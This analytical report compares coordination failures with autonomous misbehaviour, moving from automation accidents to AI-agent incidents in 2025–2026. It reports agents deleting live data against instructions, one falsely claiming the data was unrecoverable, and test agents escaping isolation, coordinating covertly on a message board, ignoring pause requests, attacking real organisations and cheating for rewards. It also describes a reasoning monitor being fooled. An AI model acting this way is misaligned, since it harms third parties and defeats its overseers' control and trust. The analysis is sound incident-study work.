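During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. These three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's twelve engagements in the war. Ding argues that the main breakdown was between the people who built the software and the people who used it. Raytheon, the contractor, developed automatic modes that relied on crews to step in when the software misjudged a target, but it didn't test whether crews could do this until it was too late to change the basic design. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Other explanations account for some of what happened. Two radars working close together had produced a false missile track before the F/A-18C shooting, which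 looks like the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow describes, and the crews were inexperienced and relied too heavily on the software. Ding replies that false tracks played no part in the other two incidents and that even an experienced crew would have had little time. But his evidence somewhat weakens his own account. Training exercises had already shown that the system was poor at telling friends from enemies, and testers had found that it could mistake aircraft for missiles aimed at its radar. Crews weren't trained on that risk and might have been more careful if they had been, but the Army and Raytheon can't have failed to fix the problem merely because nobody had told them about it.

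### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when, at the car's speed of 45 mph, she was about 110 metres away. Fortune (2019) reported that the software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement and started predicting her path again, so it never detected that she was crossing in front of the car. The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software never classified her correctly, although Smart Cities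 Dive lists "pedestrian" among the labels it used.

About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had worried about sudden braking for false alarms, so it designed the system to hold back the brakes for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. By then the crash was unavoidable, and Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only reduce the force of a crash and left that to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, the company said the two systems were incompatible.

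The operator was looking down at her phone near the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018) focused on the car's failure to alert her to a possible collision, even though Uber's design made her responsible for responding to an emergency. Judging by the takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, an alert when the software finally recognised the danger would still have come too late for most people.

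The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had made this likely by not properly assessing the risks of its tests, not supervising its operators effectively and not having an adequate way to counter complacency. The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture, which included a lack of staff with a background in safety management. Streetsblog reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash.

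The single operator had to both watch the road and deal with messages from the test system. Parasuraman's experiments had shown 25 years earlier that people monitor automation badly when they have other tasks to do. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, so Uber could have checked footage of earlier trips to see whether its operators were watching the road. The NTSB's criticism of Uber's supervision suggests that the company made little use of the footage.

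### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the car's data for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. It responded by pulling over, which gets a car out of traffic after a minor side impact but was a terrible response to the actual collision. Wiener had warned about machines that are literal-minded in this way. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software had not kept track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the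 impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The dragging resulted mainly from a component fault, not from a misunderstanding of another party's plan or authority. More information about Cruise's staff would not have helped the car locate the pedestrian. A handoff to a person might still have prevented the harm. Cruise could have required the car to remain stopped after any collision until a person had checked the camera images, but this would have left more stationary cars blocking streets.

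A different failure occurred when Cruise employees met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the employees had meant to rely on a video of the accident to show what had happened. Connection problems disrupted the video in some meetings, and the employees did not tell the regulators about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this.

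If the employees believed that everyone had seen the whole video, they made the mistake that Klein and colleagues describe, taking a lack of questions as a sign that people knew. Quinn Emanuel leaned towards this reading. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the evidence established deliberate deception. But Cruise was paying the firm, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. If the employees knew what the regulators were missing and kept quiet, this was not a coordination breakdown.

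### Waymo in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions, where some blocked other traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up and cars waited in the road. The queueing arithmetic predicts this overload when one event affects a whole fleet.

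The cars stayed within their instructions and were, if anything, too cautious. The same caution would have been a sensible safeguard for the Cruise car after its collision, but here it caused an obstruction. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. This suggests that its rules for the cars depended on quicker answers than its remote staff could give in a citywide emergency. If so, the problem was a coordination breakdown inside the company as well as a shortage of staff.

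That conclusion depends on Waymo's own description of the incident. To test it, an investigator would need to know how many requests arrived, how long the cars waited, and whether anyone at Waymo had planned for a power cut of this size. The investigator would also have to separate the cars waiting for an answer from those stopped for other reasons, such as traffic jams.

### Accidents without a denominator

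Investigators mostly study events that ended badly, so they see few cases where people took over from the automation and prevented an accident. Before Air France 447 crashed in 2009, other crews had lost their speed readings in icy conditions and landed safely. Investigators also know how a flight ended, so they can pick out warning signs that looked ordinary at the time.

Most unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or otherwise badly set up, end in a safe landing, so it can be misleading to treat one as the obvious cause of a crash. AIN (2014) describes data from observers who recorded unstable approaches while riding in airliner cockpits on normal flights. In 87% of cases, the crew landed safely and within all limits. In another 10%, nobody was hurt but the landing exceeded a limit, for example by running off the end of the runway. Crews followed the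 textbook response in the remaining 3%, breaking off the approach to try again, but they also exceeded some limit in 98% of those attempts.

KUNC (2011) reported that safety auditors had found manual flying errors on one in four normal flights. If investigators found such errors on a quarter of accident flights, the errors would be no more common on those flights than on normal ones. To make a similar comparison for coordination breakdowns, researchers would need to know how often crews misunderstand each other or their automation on normal flights.

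Voluntary reports are incomplete. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a NASA database to which flight crews and air traffic controllers can report problems in confidence and without punishment. Even with that protection, people can't report confusion they never noticed, and pilots have little reason to report a flight that went well.

*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) used NTSB records covering aircraft from three large manufacturers between 1983 and 1999. Automation problems made no statistically significant contribution to the total number of accidents, whereas mechanical problems did (p = 0.04). The test seems to have used only about sixteen data points, presumably one for each year, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also depended on investigators recognising and recording automation problems. Even so,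 the result is some evidence against the view that coordination breakdowns dominated accidents in those years.

Accident reports also leave out the crashes that automation prevented. Woods and Sarter, who spent much of their careers documenting automation surprises, acknowledge in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) that new flight deck technology had benefited safety.

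Hindsight is less likely to distort criticism that was recorded before an accident. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Three weeks later, the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, published a long list of weaknesses in the testing of the ship's Aegis combat system. Ding points out that the auditors had done their interviews before the shooting, so knowledge of it could not have shaped the answers. By contrast, the Navy's 153-page report on the shooting mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis.

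A more basic limitation is that finding no autonomous misbehaviour in these cases can't show that it is rare among AI agents. An autopilot from 2009 or a self-driving car from 2018 had little ability to pursue a goal that its designers had not given it, so its failures were almost bound to come from faulty parts, bad designs or confused people. AI agents choose their own steps and can reach many more systems.

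### Coordination or a software fault?

Some engineers would say that these coordination breakdowns are just software failures. They would argue that the Uber car would have stopped if it had recognised the pedestrian, so explaining the crash doesn't require a theory about handoffs.

*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises a classification by Skraaning and colleagues that distinguishes faults in single components, failures that spread through several systems, and designs that don't take proper account of human abilities and limitations. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that automation can work exactly as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident, because its displays give the crew an incomplete or wrong picture.

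The Uber crash is a good test because there is evidence about what would have happened with different software and with a different operator. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car would then have been about 80 metres away, far enough to stop with fairly moderate braking. This is Uber's own estimate, but if it is right, better software would have prevented the crash without any action by the operator.

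According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have done so too. This doesn't by itself make the crash a coordination breakdown. The operator knew she was supposed to watch the road, and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the automated system as a factor. Looking at a phone despite knowing this is neglecting a duty, and it would be a stretch to call it a misunderstanding.

The operator did not know, however, that the software had been changing its classification of something ahead for several seconds. She could have acted on that information without knowing what the object was. An alert five seconds before the impact would have given her longer than most drivers need to take over. Designing the alert would not have been simple, because one that sounded at every change of label might have gone off so often that operators ignored it. Uber relied on her to handle emergencies but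 had no effective way of checking that she was paying attention. Both gaps meet the working test, because each party lacked knowledge of the other's state and better knowledge could have prevented the crash.

The objection is therefore right about the misclassification, which was a software fault and is no better understood under another name, but it is wrong about the braking. Uber had designed the software to hold back the brakes, so a programmer looking for errors in that part of the code would have found it working correctly. Better recognition of pedestrians would have saved Herzberg, but it would not have helped with the next object that the software failed to recognise if the car again left emergency braking to the operator without warning her.

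## Incident reports from companies running AI agents, 2025–2026

AI agents have far more opportunity than an autopilot to exceed their authority, so incidents involving them are a harder test of the claim that coordination breakdowns cause more failures than autonomous misbehaviour. The evidence is also weaker, because most accounts of these incidents come from the company that built the agent, the company that ran it or a customer who lost data, whereas the NTSB investigated Uber from outside.

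### Two deletions and a rebuilt environment

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. According to his public posts at the time, he declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

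The deletion was autonomous misbehaviour, because the agent had the instruction and broke it. If Lemkin had known what it was about to do, he could only have stopped it. But he also seems to have misunderstood the freeze, which was a sentence in a chat. Nothing in the product enforced it or kept the agent away from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases. With that separation, the same violation would have destroyed only test data. The agent's false report about the restore function was a failed handoff, which could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

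The argument at Amazon was about permissions. In mid-December 2025, engineers at its cloud business let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. For 13 hours, customers in part of mainland China could not use a service that tracks their cloud costs.

When the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon called it a "user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It added that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent outage involving an AI tool, and that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and without the usual approval from a second person. A senior employee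 called the outages small but foreseeable.

Kiro didn't break an instruction in either account, so it is hard to call this autonomous misbehaviour. If Amazon is right, the outage was a coordination breakdown, because somebody thought the engineer's permissions were narrower than they were, and correcting that belief would have prevented it. If the employees are right that the outage was foreseeable, managers may have understood the risk and accepted it, which would be a bad decision rather than a misunderstanding. Amazon's comparison with manual changes is a little too convenient, because an engineer with excessive permissions would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a problem in it. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review such changes, so it evidently thought the missing check mattered.

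In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database and backups in about nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that he had given a routine job in a test environment to an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a login problem, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and hadn't realised that it could delete anything. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. It later recovered the data.

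Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment. Crane and Railway also had different understandings of what the key could do. Crane would presumably have kept the key out of the agent's reach if he had known. The incident was therefore both autonomous misbehaviour and a coordination breakdown between a customer and a supplier. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a confession listing the rules it had broken, which the press quoted widely. Such a confession is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an error even when that explanation is wrong.

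### Anthropic and Irregular

AI companies test how well new models can hack before releasing them, and often hire outside firms, such as Irregular, to build the tests. In Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic ran the exercises without the safeguards it adds to released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The exercises were therefore safe only if sealed off from the internet.

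Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Anthropic believed that the test machines had no internet access and told its Claude models so in the instructions. The machines were connected, but neither firm knew.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its records for similar cases. By 24 July it had found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

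Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those in which it never looked outside the exercise, so this is not the rate at which a model attacks a real system once it has found one.

The failure occurred in communicating the description of the test between the two firms. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* partly explains how this could happen. The firm runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within two or three days, and sometimes deliberately provides controlled internet access because real attackers have it. The two firms therefore couldn't assume that every test worked the same way. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. It also noted that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, which makes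 a real attack hard to spot.

In one exercise, the invented target company shared its name with a real web domain. Irregular attributed this to "human oversight", meaning a mistake, since its check for existing companies had missed the domain. The two firms describe the instructions differently, which matters for judging how far the model exceeded its authority. Anthropic said that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Irregular said that the instructions for this exercise included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. These statements could both be true, because giving a model an address doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

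#### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. The company argued that the models had done what the exercise asked but were mistaken about where they were. If that is right, the incidents were almost entirely coordination breakdowns.

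Its own report contained evidence against this. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning, but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic revised its view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. It now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, in which they kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

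The revision is based partly on an experiment that is close to a direct run of the working test. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they still attacked.

| Model | What it did | When it met signs that the target was real | With changed evidence, or in repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of company data | Recognised a real company and carried on | Attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it |
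| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, then used credentials from one of them | Reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped | Carried on in most repeat runs |

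Better information about authority made a large difference for Opus 4.7, as it should in a coordination breakdown. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, so its false belief looks more like an excuse for the attack than a cause of it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

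Another comparison tested different models in the same simulated version of a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This difference suggests that the misunderstanding between the firms was not the only cause of the harmful actions. Anthropic was cautious about these results because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

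The two firms still bear some responsibility. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Because of the misunderstanding, the models could reach real companies, and what happened to those companies depended on how the models behaved.

The biased reasoning could also mislead whoever was checking it. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. In this case of shared blind spots, the model's error caused the monitor's error.

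#### What the first search missed

While collecting records for an outside review in August, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident is unusual in that, according to Anthropic's brief description, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic hasn't yet investigated the case in depth. If the description is accurate, the test lacked a basic form of escalation, a way for the agent to tell somebody that it was stuck.

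The outside reviewer is METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers AI research inside the company and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The September reassessment is more critical than the July report, but it is still Anthropic's judgement of its own models.

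Other companies had the same trouble with Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose models had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI also attributed its case to a misconfiguration that gave models access to the public internet. Irregular treats all these disclosures as one underlying issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular's account examines only the one with the shared company name, and quoted a critic who accused the firm of wordplay. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of its repairs. The number of failures could be one or half a dozen, depending on whether one counts the set-up mistake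 or the break-ins that resulted.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls isolating them from the internet and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents did not gain access because of a misunderstanding about the set-up.

People at OpenAI had expected parts of this for more than six weeks. OpenAI's 26 August technical report shows who knew what.

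| Date (2026) | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | One internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that should be working separately are exchanging information. It also sees cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test and find that agents are using a message board. The on-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
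| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes an internal service crash. Responders discover that someone or something has taken administrator-level control of the service, and they take it offline. The leaders responsible for the response don't know about the message board or grasp its significance. |
| 6–7 July | Staff bring a rebuilt service online, which also wipes the message board. Hacking tests resume. |
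| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask whether the incident has affected its own data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity. It finds Hugging Face credentials in files they left behind, and Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them. |
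| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement. |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked the victim company for information about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. The two companies understood the incident very differently, and neither had a full account of it until they compared the stolen credentials.

The more damaging gap was inside OpenAI, where the leaders handling the crash didn't know about the message board. By 5 July, at least two groups of employees had come across it: the team that saw it in May and the responders who investigated the June alert. Unaware of it, the leaders treated the problem as a compromised service. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests. These repairs were reasonable for the fault they could see, but the agents could share discoveries, so only one had to find another way out. The agents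 were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed.

This is close to the pattern Klein and colleagues found, in which people don't ask about something because they don't know there is anything to ask about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges the gap, and the company says it is still reviewing the practices behind it. OpenAI has not explained why the information from May and June did not reach the people in charge in July.

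Passing the information on might not have been enough. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board and trying to move through the network, and the on-call staff still advised against stopping the test. Perhaps the staff saw hacking as normal in a hacking test, the same difficulty Irregular described with its logs. They may also have been unsure whether they had the authority to halt an important evaluation. They had the information but no shared understanding of what it meant for the work, which is the distinction Lindley and colleagues draw.

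OpenAI's proposed changes suggest that it saw this problem too. It plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may decide to pause a test. On 27 June, the test continued unless someone had a strong enough reason to stop it. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

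#### What the agents did with better coordination

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and as dangerous actions "that no human directed", rather than as a mere communication problem. The agents' written reasoning supports this. One agent noted that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then appealed to its goal. It carried on despite having the relevant information about its authority, so repeating that information would probably have achieved little.

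The agents coordinated fairly well, which made the harm worse. They divided the work, offered their skills in return for help and picked up where others had stopped. They also got in each other's way at times, and some ignored requests to pause. In one case, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused on the grounds that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

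Faults in how people designed the tests and the training help to explain the agents' misbehaviour, but they don't show that people misunderstood each other. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may have had no solution. OpenAI also found that models had received rewards during training for answers they got by cheating, which would have taught them to cheat more.

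There was at least one real misunderstanding between the agents and OpenAI. Many agents had found the correct answer to their task days earlier by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read about the evaluation online and concluded that its scoring program also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour with the research organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. The companion question excludes this case from the coordination breakdowns, because agents that had kept to their task would have done no harm whatever they believed about the scoring. The working test alone, read literally, would include it, because some agents might have stopped sooner if they had known how OpenAI's version worked.

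#### Two readings of one report

Commentators emphasised different parts of the incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, focuses on the human response in its headline, although its summary also covers the agents' coordination. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly focuses on signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Before the technical report came out, an expert quoted by SANS, a security training organisation, argued that the model had done what it was told rather than gone rogue, and that the real failure was in testing and containment.

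The expert was right about containment. The claim that the model did what it was told is much harder to defend now, since OpenAI had told the agents to solve a hacking exercise in isolation, and they attacked another company. The human failure also doesn't explain why the agents started, because they were already leaving messages for one another on 12 May, two weeks before staff are first known to have noticed.

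Staff would probably have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face if they had stopped the tests in late June and kept them stopped until they understood the message board. Their confusion would probably have done no harm if the agents had stayed within their tasks. Better coordination would only have shortened the wider episode, though, because the unauthorised communication had begun before anyone could have reported it.

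### Late notice in the Medicare case

OpenAI learned of its agents' access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, some time before it told the Australian government.

The delay can't have caused the access, but until the government knew about the intrusion, it couldn't examine its records, close the route or warn people. Whether the delay was a coordination breakdown depends on the reason for it. It was one if OpenAI's staff thought somebody else had told the government, or didn't know whose job it was. If the company knew the government hadn't been told and chose to wait, the delay was a decision about disclosure rather than a failure of coordination. Cruise's meetings with its regulators raised the same question, and the answer came out only through a criminal case.

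Other episodes reached the public through journalists. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters made it public. In October, the programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a running list of accidental attacks by AI systems, quoted a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had described the activity without naming the websites, and the newspaper learned the rest from two people who knew about the incidents.

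### The working test, case by case

As at Meta, the companies have a stake in how they classify these incidents. Amazon's description suits it because it sells Kiro, and Anthropic's first assessment was more favourable to its models than its second. But a customer who has lost a database has reason to blame the supplier's agent, and OpenAI may prefer to attribute its incident to powerful models rather than to staff who didn't pass on a warning. METR and Redwood examined the OpenAI agents' behaviour independently, but the timeline of what OpenAI's employees knew comes from OpenAI.

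The table gives the answers to the working test and its companion question for each case. These answers are judgements about what would have happened, and several would change if an outside investigator found that somebody knew more than the company has admitted. The cases are famous, so the number of rows in each category doesn't show how common each cause is.

| Case | With correct knowledge of the other parties | If the AI had kept to its instructions and authority | Main cause |
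|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Possibly prevented, if Lemkin had known that nothing enforced the freeze | Prevented | Misbehaviour |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Prevented on Amazon's account, doubtful on its employees' | Probably no difference, since neither account has Kiro breaking an instruction | Coordination breakdown, or a risk that managers accepted |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Prevented, if Crane had known what the key could do | Prevented | Both |
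| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Prevented, because the firms would have sealed the test | Unclear until there is a fuller investigation | Coordination breakdown, with misbehaviour unresolved |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Prevented in the same way | Probably prevented, though the prompt set no clear limits | Coordination breakdown, made worse by recklessness |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Prevented in the same way | Prevented, if the model had acted on the signs that the internet was real | Both |
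| Anthropic's internal research model | Prevented in the same way | Probably prevented or shortened, though the prompt set no clear limits | Coordination breakdown, with some misbehaviour |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May–July 2026 | Shortened. The July attack was preventable if staff had also acted on the warnings | Prevented | Misbehaviour, which a coordination breakdown allowed to continue |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Notice to the government would have come sooner, but the access would still have happened | The delay has no bearing on this | For the delay, a coordination breakdown or a deliberate choice |

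## Field studies and counts of incidents

Most misunderstandings between people and AI systems probably waste a few hours of someone's time and never appear in the news. To find out how common they are, researchers have to observe ordinary work or count incidents in large collections.

### Teams with shared records

In 2026, Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research followed three teams whose members came to understand the work differently even though the teams' records stayed available.

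A small scientific team kept a repository of slides, notes, definitions and earlier results that both people and agents could read. Between March and June, researchers studying the team held two group interviews and four individual ones, observed five working sessions and read selected transcripts of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Before an analysis, the team had an agent ask structured questions one at a time. Three people gave three different answers to one of these questions. The team settled such differences by talking, but much of what they said was never added to the repository. Colleagues from other disciplines then received the agent's code and analyses without the reasons behind them.

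Seven members of a machine-learning research team took part in a workshop, individual interviews and a follow-up survey between February and June. The team relied on meetings to stay aligned. It had written objectives and slides from every two-week planning cycle, but members described thinking they were pursuing the same objective when they understood its priorities differently. They often noticed these differences only at the next meeting. Agents made the differences worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

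The third team was the researchers' own. From March to October, it stored its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts where its agents could read them. The agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often changed its thinking in meetings without updating them, so an agent could follow an outdated goal exactly.

These cases are good evidence that shared documents alone don't keep people and agents coordinated. They give little indication of how often the drift does harm, which Lindley and colleagues did not measure. The researchers call the cases "illustrative and generative rather than confirmatory". The teams were small, one team was studying itself, and AI helped to analyse the material.

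### How developers supervise coding agents

Coding agents leave logs, so researchers can count what thousands of users do. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that publishes their conversations with coding agents alongside the resulting code. They used a language model to classify the users' replies, after comparing its labels with those of human experts.

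In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This fits the earlier finding that language models ask fewer questions than people do. Developers seem to want more questions, at least at certain points. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical code.

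More questions would not help at every point, however. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study with 229 prompts from the AI, developers engaged with 52% of the prompts that appeared when they were saving finished work to the project, but only 31% of those that appeared after they had declined an AI edit.

People pushed back in almost half of all turns, but coordination didn't necessarily break down each time. Much of the pushback is ordinary repair, of the kind that Clark and Brennan described in conversation. People often work out what they want by looking at a first attempt, and the language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. Repair doesn't catch every problem, however. In the 41% of sessions where agents wrote practically all the code that developers kept, a security scanner found about 3.8 times as many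 new weaknesses per line as in code that people wrote themselves, though the tasks may also have differed.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, went further and looked for causes. They searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About a quarter of the sessions came from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, so the two studies are not independent. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes and, on a second pass, rejected almost half of them for lack of evidence. It then assigned causes to the remaining 16,118, sometimes more than one each:

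| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the developer had requested | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.3% |
| The agent's default habits overrode an explicit preference | 2.4% |

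Taken literally, the table is evidence against the claim that coordination breakdowns cause more failures than autonomous misbehaviour. An agent that doesn't follow a clear instruction is acting outside its instructions, and this happened more than twice as often as ambiguity. Many of the violations were small. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or turned a minimal database change into a full migration. Few people think of such things when they worry about misbehaving AI, but the definition covers them, and it would be unfair to leave them out if small misunderstandings are counted.

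This result is uncertain, though. Ambiguous instructions and lost context together account for at most 20% of episodes, but if every unexplained episode were also a coordination breakdown, the total would be about 47%. Tang and colleagues counted only failures that developers complained about in the chat, which probably inflates the share of ignored instructions, because developers are likely to complain when the agent ignores an explicit order but may just fix a small bug themselves.

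In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, an agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

### AI in hospital work

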